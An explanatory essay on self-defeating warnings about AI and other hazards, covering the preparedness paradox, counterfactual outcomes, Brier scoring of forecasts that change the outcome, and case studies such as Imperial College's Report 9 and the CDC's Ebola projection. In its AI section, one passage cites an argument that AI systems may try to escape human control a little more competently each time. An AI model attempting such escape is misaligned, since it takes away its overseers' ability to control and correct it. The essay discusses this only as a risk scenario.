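# Self-defeating warnings about AI and how to score forecasts that changed the outcome

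## What a self-defeating warning is

A self-defeating warning prompts a response that prevents or reduces the harm the warning describes. An old example is in the biblical Book of Jonah, where the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. The better-known counterpart is the self-fulfilling prophecy, as when a false rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Both can occur only when the people who hear a forecast are able to change what it describes, so a forecast of an eclipse can be neither.

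People can act on warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and developers and governments have acted on some of them. When the harm did not then appear, some observers concluded that the danger was never serious, and others that the response worked. These disputes are hard to settle partly because of the words people use for statements about the future.

### Predictions, warnings and projections

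A prediction is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, taking into account how people will respond. A traveller who says "we will catch the 9:15" has already allowed for the taxi she plans to take. A warning is a statement of what will happen unless somebody acts, such as "you will miss the 9:15 unless you leave now." A no-intervention projection is a model run or scenario showing what happens if nobody changes course. For example, a household spreadsheet might extend this month's spending and show an empty account by December. The person who made it may expect to cut back before then, so the projection does not contradict her prediction that the account will still have money in it.

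The traveller's prediction is false if he misses the train. The warning is false only if the listener could have left later and still caught the train, so catching it after leaving at once does not refute the warning. Speakers often drop the "unless" clause, perhaps because a flat statement of disaster moves people more than a conditional one. Listeners then hold them to a prediction they may not have meant. The omission also lets someone whose prediction has failed claim afterwards that it was a warning.

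### From warning to verdict

A dispute over cured meat shows how a warning can prompt a response that reduces the hazard and so leads people to judge the warning wrong. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes how concern arose in the United States in the 1970s when scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react in the body to form nitrosamines, a group of known carcinogens. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add compounds that inhibit the reaction. Within a year of the start of the department's monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Twenty years later the critics Lieberman and Kwon counted the alarm over cured meat among the "greatest unfounded health scares" of their day. The record establishes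 the decline in nitrosamines but not how many cancers it prevented.

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. After a successful response, people can see what the precautions cost but not the harm they prevented, which encourages this tendency. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, whereas the costs of failing to act are less tangible and usually come later.

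In AI, the same sequence begins with a test result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures by developers, platforms or governments that make harmful use of AI more difficult or easier to detect. The companies were testing for uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other resources. Failing to rule out uplift is a weaker finding than showing it, so if no attack follows, the companies may have prevented one or may have guarded against a capability that the models lacked.

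Safeguards do not cover every model equally. Bengio (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describes developers layering them across training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that one failure does not expose the whole system. But anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, without the developer's safeguards. Such models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year at the time of that update. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 assessment, notes that their misuse is particularly hard to prevent and trace. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay a harm without preventing it.

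Some people who warn about AI openly hope to be proved wrong in this way. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book was written in the hope of waking the world to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If governments heeded the warning and nobody died, the title would look foolish to readers who took it as a prediction. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the preparedness paradox to AI safety and calls it "almost always a communication issue". That is too hopeful, because clear communication can restore the missing "unless" but cannot show what would have happened if people had ignored the warning.

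### Rose's "prevention paradox"

Commentators often call the same error the "prevention paradox", particularly since the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people questioned restrictions because the spread experts had projected did not occur. The phrase originally had a different meaning, which goes back to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's 1981 article on heart disease, *Strategy of prevention*. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* summarizes his point that a measure with large benefits for a population may offer little to each participant. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives a related version, in which most of the burden of a disease comes from the many people at low or moderate risk rather than the few at high risk.

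A made-up example shows how the two versions fit together. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 10% risk of a disease and 100,000 people each face a 1% risk. The first group will have about 100 cases and the second about 1,000. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by a tenth prevents about 100 cases in the larger group, as many as the smaller group would have had in total. Yet the risk to each person in the larger group falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

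Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Rose's paradox holds even when everyone knows exactly how many cases the measure prevents, whereas the preparedness paradox is an error about how bad things would have been without the measure. Public support for prevention is likely to be weak in both cases.

### Five explanations of an uneventful outcome

When someone warns of a harm and it does not appear, there are five possible explanations: the threat was overestimated, the response worked, an unrelated change removed the threat, luck prevented the harm, or the harm is late or unseen. More than one may apply to the same case.

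The US swine flu scare of 1976 illustrates overestimation. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The strain resembled the influenza that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919. According to Hansen and Tickner, officials knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. The programme reached about 40 million of 200 million Americans and caused some deaths. The epidemic never came, and the programme can hardly be the reason, since four in five people were unvaccinated.

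Acid rain is a better candidate for a response that worked. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that sulphur and nitrogen deposition had damaged sensitive high-elevation forests in the eastern United States, and that more forests might suffer if deposition did not fall. This is good evidence that the threat was real, although critics wrote in hindsight that acid rain had posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. The finding does not measure how much damage the emissions controls averted.

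An unrelated change can unintentionally reduce a danger. In September 1974 American utilities had 191 nuclear plants under construction, under review, on order or announced. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 of these projects and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner attribute this mainly to inflation, borrowing costs and weak demand for electricity, and only partly to public opposition. Fewer plants mean fewer opportunities for an accident, but a campaigner who had warned of accidents could claim little credit for the change.

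Luck is harder to document because it leaves no evidence. A disaster with a 70% chance of happening will not happen three times in ten. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, an online essay, describes two hypothetical civilisations, one that detects and deflects asteroids and another that does nothing. As long as no asteroid strikes, both regard their strategy as a success. If one does strike the second civilisation, nobody is left there to revise that judgment, so all the surviving judgments of doing nothing are favourable.

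The last possibility is that the harm is still coming or has happened unnoticed. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. The diseases it causes can take decades to develop, so an observer who saw no harm after five years would have learned very little.

Hansen and Tickner also tried to establish how many supposed false alarms really were false, a project they first published with Krayer von Krauss in the journal article *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They collected 88 cases in which other writers had alleged overreaction to an environmental or health risk. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose it. Four cases met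 the test: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence remained unsettled in another third. Most of the rest did not meet the definition for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the count doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The cases came mostly from a few works that catalogue alleged overreactions, so they can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general turn out to be baseless. The definition also excludes the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because no government restricted the vaccine. The count does support the narrower claim that people who declare an old alarm baseless have often done so wrongly or too soon.

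### The outcome nobody observes

Choosing among the five explanations would be easy if one could look up the no-response outcome, meaning what would have happened had nobody acted on the warning. The difference between that outcome and what happened is the averted harm. Statisticians have a standard account of why the first quantity is always missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit *u*, which may be a person, a country or a piece of equipment, that can receive either a treatment *t* or a control condition *c*. He writes Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the result under treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the result under control, and defines the effect of the treatment as

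Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

If the treatment is a response to a warning and Y is the amount of harm, then Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is the harm without a response, and the averted harm is Y<sub>c</sub>(u) − Y<sub>t</sub>(u), the treatment effect with its sign reversed. We can observe only one of these two outcomes for any unit, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". A textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient named Joyce who lives four more years after the standard treatment. She would have lived only one more year after a new surgery, but no observation of Joyce can reveal that.

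He describes two general ways around it. The one he calls scientific assumes that a unit behaves the same way on different occasions. For example, someone who has flicked a light switch many times concludes that the room would have stayed dark without the last flick. The statistical one estimates an average effect, rather than the effect on a single unit, by comparing units that received the treatment with others that did not. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A researcher studying the Year 2000 computer problem can at least compare countries that prepared with countries that did not, but when a danger threatens the whole world once, there is no earlier trial or second world to use for comparison.

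Holland's insistence that an effect is always relative to a specified alternative also applies here. "Nobody acts" can mean that governments pass no law, that companies also do nothing, or that individuals carry on as before even as the damage grows. Each version has its own no-response outcome, so two people may disagree about the averted harm because they have different versions in mind.

### Scoring a forecast

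The resolution of a forecasting question is the ruling on how it turned out. Forecasters who state probabilities are usually scored against it. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) and tried it on rain forecasts. His version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the one-number version.

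Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is *q* and states *p*, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes in a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she exaggerates to certainty.

Unlike rain, people respond to forecasts. Suppose a warner gives a 70% probability of some harm and a sceptic gives 5%. People act on the warning and nothing happens. The warner scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the sceptic 0.05² = 0.0025. Had the harm occurred, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.9025. The scoring ignores what would have happened if no one had acted, so the sceptic wins by the same margin whether the action averted a catastrophe or accomplished nothing.

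The warner and the sceptic may not have disagreed. The warner may have meant 70% if nobody acted, and the sceptic may have meant 5% given the action she expected others to take. A conditional forecast would make this difference clear, because it gives the probability of an event if some other event or policy occurs. The warner could forecast 70% without action and 5% with it. Once people have acted, only the 5% forecast can be scored. The 70% forecast has become a counterfactual forecast, a probability for what would have happened under a course that was not taken, so there is no outcome to score it against.

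## Theory: what an uneventful outcome can and cannot show

An uneventful outcome still provides some evidence about whether the threat was real. The amount depends mainly on how strong the response was, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### The arithmetic of a quiet outcome

Take an observer who starts out 50% sure that a threat is real. A real threat causes harm with probability 0.8 if everyone ignores it, and an unreal one never does. Everyone ignores it and nothing happens. Either the threat was unreal, which had a probability of 0.5, or it was real and people were lucky, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Her belief that the threat was real should therefore fall to

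0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If a response halves the risk, a real threat causes harm with probability 0.4 and passes without harm with probability 0.6. By the same calculation, her belief falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. If the response cuts the risk by 90%, a real threat passes without harm with probability 0.92, and her belief falls only to 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.5), or about 48%.

A quiet outcome after a strong response is therefore very weak evidence that the warning was wrong, and no evidence that it was right. The outcome is always quiet if the threat was not real and only sometimes quiet if it was, so a quiet outcome can never raise the probability that the threat was real. People who argue that the precautions must have worked because nothing happened are assuming that there was something to prevent.

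The result also depends on where the observer starts:

| Response | Belief after a quiet outcome, starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| Halves the risk | 6% | 38% | 84% |
| Cuts the risk by 90% | 9% | 48% | 89% |

When nothing happens after the strong response, someone who began at 10% and someone who began at 90% still disagree almost as much as before, and neither has reasoned badly. Repeated quiet years eventually lower both estimates. If the same threat returns every year, independently of the year before, and meets the same strong response each time, an observer who began at 50% will be at about 30% after ten quiet years.

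The table assumes that everyone knows how well the response works. Suppose instead that the observer thinks the response is equally likely to cut a real risk by 90% or to do nothing. Before the outcome, she gives 50% to "no threat", 25% to "real threat, effective response" and 25% to "real threat, useless response". After a quiet outcome, these become about 64%, 29% and 6%. Her overall belief in the threat has fallen, but her belief that the threat was real and the response effective has risen a little. People who say there was no threat and people who say the response worked can both claim support from the same event, because the third possibility became much less likely.

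### When a published forecast can be accurate

So far the strength of the response has been fixed. If people respond more strongly to a more alarming forecast, there may be no probability that would still be right once published. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that economic forecasts could not be right, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously (without jumps) with the published figure.

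Suppose the true risk of some harm is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the published probability *p*. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, people take strong precautions and the risk drops to 0.32. If she then corrects her forecast to 0.32, people relax and the risk rises to about 0.61. But if she publishes 0.5, the risk is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches her forecast. A forecast that stays accurate after people react to it is self-consistent. In this example she could also reach 0.5 by trial and error, because each correction overshoots by less than the one before.

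Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use a square to show why a self-consistent forecast must exist if the risk changes continuously with the published figure. The published figure runs along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, so self-consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal. When a higher forecast always lowers the risk, as with a self-defeating warning, the line slopes down and touches the diagonal only once. Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several such points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run would be accurate if it printed 10%, 60% or 90%.

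The guarantee disappears if the response has a threshold. Suppose officials act only when the published probability is 50% or more, and their action cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. No published figure can then be accurate, however much the forecaster knows, because any figure below 50% leaves the risk at 80% and any figure of 50% or more lowers it to 10%.

How often this happens in practice is disputed. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think continuous reactions are rare in society. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. But a jump matters less when many people respond separately. If a thousand households each have their own threshold for buying flood insurance, the total response rises fairly smoothly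 with the forecast. The threshold problem is most serious when one body makes one large decision, as is often the case with warnings of catastrophe.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster facing a threshold can still be right on average if she randomizes. In the officials' case, she could publish 49% about 56% of the time and 50% otherwise. Over many such occasions, the average forecast and the average frequency of harm would both be a little over 49%. But the individual forecasts would be poor, because they barely differ while the risk is 80% on some occasions and 10% on others. The officials would also fail to act more than half the time. Perdomo makes the same point about accuracy with his own example, in which the forecasts match the outcomes on average but explain none of the variation in them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends a better solution, which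 is to publish a conditional forecast of 80% if the officials do nothing and 10% if they act.

Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 argument requires her to know how far people will believe her. If they react only half as strongly as she expects, the risk in the first example becomes 0.8 − 0.3*p*. Her forecast of 50% then produces a risk of 65%, and the self-consistent forecast is about 62%. In his own model, accurate public forecasts are possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe them, provided that enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically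 correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

The Brier score rewards honesty when the forecast can't affect the outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it generally doesn't when the forecast can. In the half-believed example, the honest forecast is about 62%, yet the forecaster gets a slightly better expected score by publishing 59%. The lower figure makes people a little less careful, which makes the harm a little more likely and so a little easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about her score may therefore have a reason to leave people in slightly more danger. The gain in this example is tiny, but errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common in simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues.

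### Sleepwalk bias

In the first example, a forecaster who ignored her own influence would publish 80% and see the risk fall to 32%. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters often make mistakes of this kind. He uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean a tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Year 2000 computer problem.

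Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it, and speakers often switch between predictions and warnings. He adds that this switching may be useful. Everyone expects somebody to act, so "disaster will follow if nobody acts" alarms few people, while a flat prediction of disaster may move them. In the first example, publishing a forecast of 100% would cut the risk to 20%, whereas the accurate forecast leaves it at 50%. But this works only while people believe the forecaster. If they come to react half as strongly, the same exaggeration leaves the risk at 50%.

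If Schubert is right, people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) may be too pessimistic. But an optimistic forecast can also defeat itself by making people careless, so he doesn't conclude that they should relax.

The argument's weak point is its selection of examples. Readers of the essay quickly produced opposing cases. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the *Titanic* failed to fill the lifeboats in over two and a half hours. Schubert replied that he claimed only that people sleepwalk less often than others expect, not that they never do. A handful of examples on either side can't settle a claim about frequency. As one reader noted, that would take a representative sample of warnings, which is hard to assemble. Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms had the same limitation.

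In some of the supposed successes, people may not have responded to the warning. The cartoonist Scott Adams proposed a stronger rule, that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, and offered the absence of nuclear war as evidence. One reader objected that the Cold War ended after several close calls, when the Soviet Union collapsed peacefully and surprised almost everyone. That looks more like luck and an unrelated change than foresight. Even a very large sample of past cases cannot include human extinction.

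Schubert later added a list of conditions under which people are likely to sleepwalk, and it is more useful than the essay's general claim. They may sleepwalk when a disaster arrives too fast, when they can't easily observe it or tell whether it will happen, or when it is visible but seems less pressing than other concerns. They may also see it clearly and still fail, because they are in conflict, because each leaves the work to others, or because the problem is technically harder than they thought. He suspects forecasters take too little account of these differences.

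People who write about AI disagree over which of the conditions apply. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes a comment by Schubert, who expects the public to react more strongly to serious harm from AI than to an oil spill, because the technology is new, poorly understood and becoming more powerful every year. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AI systems may try to escape human control a little more competently each time, so that each attempt seems like old news until one succeeds.

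Even an unmistakable disaster might not slow a race between AI developers. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster has little effect on the race because the harm from a catastrophe falls equally on the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect the decision whether to deploy first. This result holds only if the disaster leaves the developers' other payoffs unchanged. A government that responded by penalizing early deployment would change them, and whether governments react is the point in dispute.

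The evidence on that is thin. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. The count is the author's own, and it covers public discussion rather than action. It still suggests that a 2023 forecast that assumed Congress would never notice the issue has already proved too pessimistic.

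### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. "We prevented it" can sound like such a claim, because the warner can say the warning was right if the harm occurs and that it worked if the harm doesn't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related criticism of the warnings themselves, particularly those in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That criticism is about forecasts of a future catastrophe, whereas a claim to have prevented one is about the past, where there may be other evidence to examine.

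The charge is fair when the quiet outcome is the only evidence a person offers. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* asserts that when humanity avoids a disaster, preparation is usually the reason. That may be true, but a list of avoided disasters can't establish it, as the arithmetic showed. The sceptic has the same difficulty, because "It was never going to happen" is also a claim about what would have happened without a response, and a quiet year after a strong response gives it almost no support.

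Either claim can be tested because it implies something about other places, other times, or the way the harm comes about. This gives us five tests. Suppose the wine growers in a valley hear that a new mildew will destroy the harvest, so they spray their vines and lose nothing.

**Did those who did not respond suffer?** If unsprayed vineyards lost their crop, the threat was real, and spraying probably saved the others. If they stayed healthy, the claim of prevention is weaker. With the numbers used earlier, suppose a single unsprayed vineyard stayed healthy when a real threat would have given it an 80% chance of ruin. The observer's probability that the threat was real would fall from 48% to about 16%. This assumes the vineyards are alike and independent, but the spraying may have kept mildew out of the whole valley, or the growers who didn't spray may have known that their slopes were too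 dry for it. The swine flu programme of 1976 clearly fails this test, since there was no epidemic among unvaccinated Americans either.

**Did harm follow when the response lapsed?** Suppose the growers stop spraying after three years and the mildew appears the next summer. This is strong evidence that the spray had been preventing it, because it compares the same vineyards with and without the spray, although an unusually wet summer could also explain the mildew. If no mildew appears, the growers learn less. The spray may never have been necessary, the danger may have passed in the meantime, or three years of spraying may have wiped the mildew out. Few governments would drop a precaution just to find out whether it was needed. But the preparedness paradox may lead them to drop it anyway, since people who have come to think a danger small are more willing to stop paying for protection.

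**Did early signs of harm appear?** Spots on the leaves before anyone sprayed would show that the mildew had arrived, though not how much of the crop it would have destroyed. Damage to high-elevation forests was a sign of this kind for acid rain. A lack of early signs counts against the warner only if that kind of threat normally produces them. *If Anyone Builds It* denies that advanced AI must produce them. That view may be correct, but people who hold it can't also treat the absence of signs as confirmation, and they give up one of the few ways to persuade a doubter in time.

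If a response reduced a harm, the harm should start to fall after the response, and after about as long as the response needs to work. If the mildew was already retreating the year before, there is little reason to credit the spray. The timing is good evidence that the rules on American bacon worked, because nitrosamines fell so soon afterwards. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the protests against nuclear plants, because economic troubles hit the industry at the same time. When a harm develops slowly, as asbestos disease does, the first few quiet years can't show whether the response worked. Good timing is also weak evidence by itself, because many other things may have changed in the same year.

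**Is the mechanism independently established?** A laboratory trial in which the spray kills the mildew would be evidence that doesn't rely on the uneventful harvest. An estimate such as "cuts the risk by 90%" also has to come from this kind of evidence. Inferring that figure from the lack of harm, and then using it to explain the lack of harm, is circular. The evidence must show both that the threat could cause the harm and that the response could stop it, because a vaccine can work against a virus that was never going to spread.

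A vineyard valley allows all five tests. A danger that threatens the whole world at once may allow only the last three, because there is no unprotected group for comparison and letting the response lapse could be fatal. A commenter on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* notes that it is hard to set up bets about what would happen without intervention when a whole community is intervening. The two sides can still agree beforehand on what they expect the remaining tests to find. A warner might name the early signs she expects within five years and how large an effect a trial of the safeguard should show. If neither appears, she can't use the quiet outcome to defend her warning.

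## Published projections compared with what happened

A published projection is a record of what was claimed and on what condition, so it should be easy to tell later whether it was wrong. Yet journalists and critics often report a projection of what would happen without intervention as a failed prediction, as they did with two well-known epidemic projections.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown, Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The researchers simulated how COVID-19 would spread between individuals in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community in Great Britain and the United States. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others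 on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

The model projected that, without any response, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Neither death toll included the additional deaths expected from overwhelmed hospitals, although projected demand for intensive care peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

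Ferguson and colleagues stated that this run assumed the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". But later in the same paragraph they wrote that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths. A reader who remembers only the verb and the number will mistake this for an unconditional prediction.

They also published runs with a response. Mitigation would slow the epidemic, while suppression would reduce the number of people each patient infects to below one, so that the epidemic shrank. These are their results for Great Britain:

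| Response | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity |
| Suppression: case isolation, distancing for everyone, school and university closures | 12,000–53,000 | 0.2–1.1 times capacity |
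| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 0.2–1.0 times capacity |

The suppression runs covered two years. Distancing and closures began whenever weekly new cases in intensive care reached a set trigger, which ranged from 60 to 400 across runs, and stopped when cases fell to a quarter of that number. A lower trigger usually meant fewer deaths. Across the different triggers and assumed rates of spread, projected deaths ranged from 5,600 to 120,000.

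On 25 March, two days into the lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the UK were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The next day The Washington Times (2020) called this a "startling turnaround". In the headline of *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK*, TheBlaze claimed that he "admits he was off".

Ferguson had not changed his projections. Sullum (2020) explained in *Reason* that the lower figure assumed the policies Britain had now adopted, which were in line with the paper's recommendations. National Review (2020) traced the figure to the model runs in which governments repeatedly lift and reimpose restrictions. One critic found it suspicious that Ferguson was crediting a lockdown only two days old, since lockdowns take weeks to work. But the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) pointed out that he was quoting the original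 paper, not claiming to have seen an effect.

The correction spread unevenly. On 28 March The Washington Times reported that the 500,000 figure still stood and was for a scenario with no measures against the virus. The Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) was meant to clear up the confusion, but it still described a new reading of the model in which the estimate shrank to 20,000 or fewer. In November The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking service, was still rebutting widely shared claims that the Imperial College scientist had predicted 500,000 deaths.

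The figure of 20,000 was much closer to a prediction, because Britain was carrying out the measures it assumed. People who called 500,000 a blunder accepted 20,000 as the correction, but it proved too low. The official UK death count passed 20,000 in late April, and within two years it exceeded even the 120,000 of the worst suppression run. Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs* gives some of his reasons for the error. In the first two weeks of March, some 1,500 to 2,000 infections had arrived unnoticed from Italy and Spain. His team had also expected care homes to fare better, but about half of the deaths had occurred there by the time he spoke to MPs.

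Defenders of the lockdown can misuse the paper too, by subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 and crediting the government with the whole difference, including deaths that frightened people would have prevented by themselves. Ferguson and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour without orders, but they published no simulation in which people did so. A later model estimate in Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* also depends on a hypothetical epidemic without interventions.

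The paper made one claim that later events could test, that infections would rebound once governments relaxed their measures. Infections surged in Britain the following autumn and winter. This is some evidence that the measures had been working, though colder weather and a more infectious variant also contributed.

### The CDC's Ebola projection

In September 2014 Ebola was spreading quickly in West Africa. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) extended the trend and projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Because they thought many cases went unreported, they also multiplied this by 2.5, which gave 1.4 million.

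Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behaviour, such as safer burials. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) repeated these assumptions for the public. The abstract of the original paper described the higher projections as "very unlikely" once the help governments had promised was in place.

Meltzer and colleagues also modeled a response in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units, or at home with precautions against infecting others, by late December. In that run, the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. In the model, patients were infectious for six days. A patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 in total, while an isolated patient infected fewer than 0.2 in total. In August only about 18% of Liberian patients were in effective isolation, so by these figures each patient infected an average of about 1.5 people.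 At 70%, the average drops to about 0.65, and the epidemic shrinks. In a similar run, starting the response a month later raised the peak from 1,335 new cases a day to 4,178.

Public coverage again gave the condition less prominence than the number. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) had "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January" in its headline, although the article mentioned the condition and the CDC director's doubts that the worst case would happen. Avian Flu Diary's *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), a blog post published the day after the estimates, complained that the caveats generally appeared much further down the page than the numbers.

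CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the projection with the cases reported by 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected without further response | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | About 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | About 7,600 | 9,409 |

Neither column includes the correction for unreported cases. Critics who set the 1.4 million against a reported total are comparing a corrected figure with an uncorrected one, although the gap in Liberia is far too large for the correction to explain.

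Liberia's figures could mean that the response was very successful or that the projection was greatly exaggerated. Neither explanation fits Sierra Leone, where there was a further response but cases still exceeded a projection that assumed none, so the method evidently did not always exaggerate. It extended each country's trend as of late August, and both trends then changed.

The timing also makes it unlikely that this warning defeated itself. Liberia's weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, shortly before the CDC published its projection. The projection may have helped sustain the response, but it can't have started the decline. Earlier warnings may have done that, and so may local efforts, such as the treatment beds and work with communities that the CDC credits for the decline in Lofa County.

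People may also have changed their behaviour without any campaign. Someone who has watched neighbours die after a funeral is likely to be more careful at the next one. The main objection to the CDC's baseline is that it left out such changes and so overstated what would have happened without outside help. Other researchers modelling Liberia at the time allowed behaviour to change during the epidemic.

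Meltzer and colleagues listed spontaneous changes in behaviour among their limitations and suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead. Yet their most quoted figure was for nearly five months after their last data. Their model had come within 10% of reported cases about two weeks ahead, but a small error in the growth rate matters far more over the longer period. A total that doubles every 20 days grows about 150-fold in nearly five months, while one that doubles every 30 days grows about 28-fold. When the CDC updated its projections in January 2015, it looked less than three months ahead and added bounds for what would happen if the share of patients without effective isolation fell or rose by a tenth each month.

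### Disputed baselines

Other disputes are mainly about whether the baseline was ever realistic. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Its standard run assumed that the forces behind past growth would continue without major change, and ended in collapse during the twenty-first century. Other runs included policies that avoided the collapse. Critics have often called the book a failed prediction that resources would soon run out, overlooking both the standard run's assumption and its date. Economists made the better objection that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes, whether or not they have read a warning. A baseline that leaves out this reaction is too pessimistic, just like an epidemic model that assumes nobody becomes more careful.

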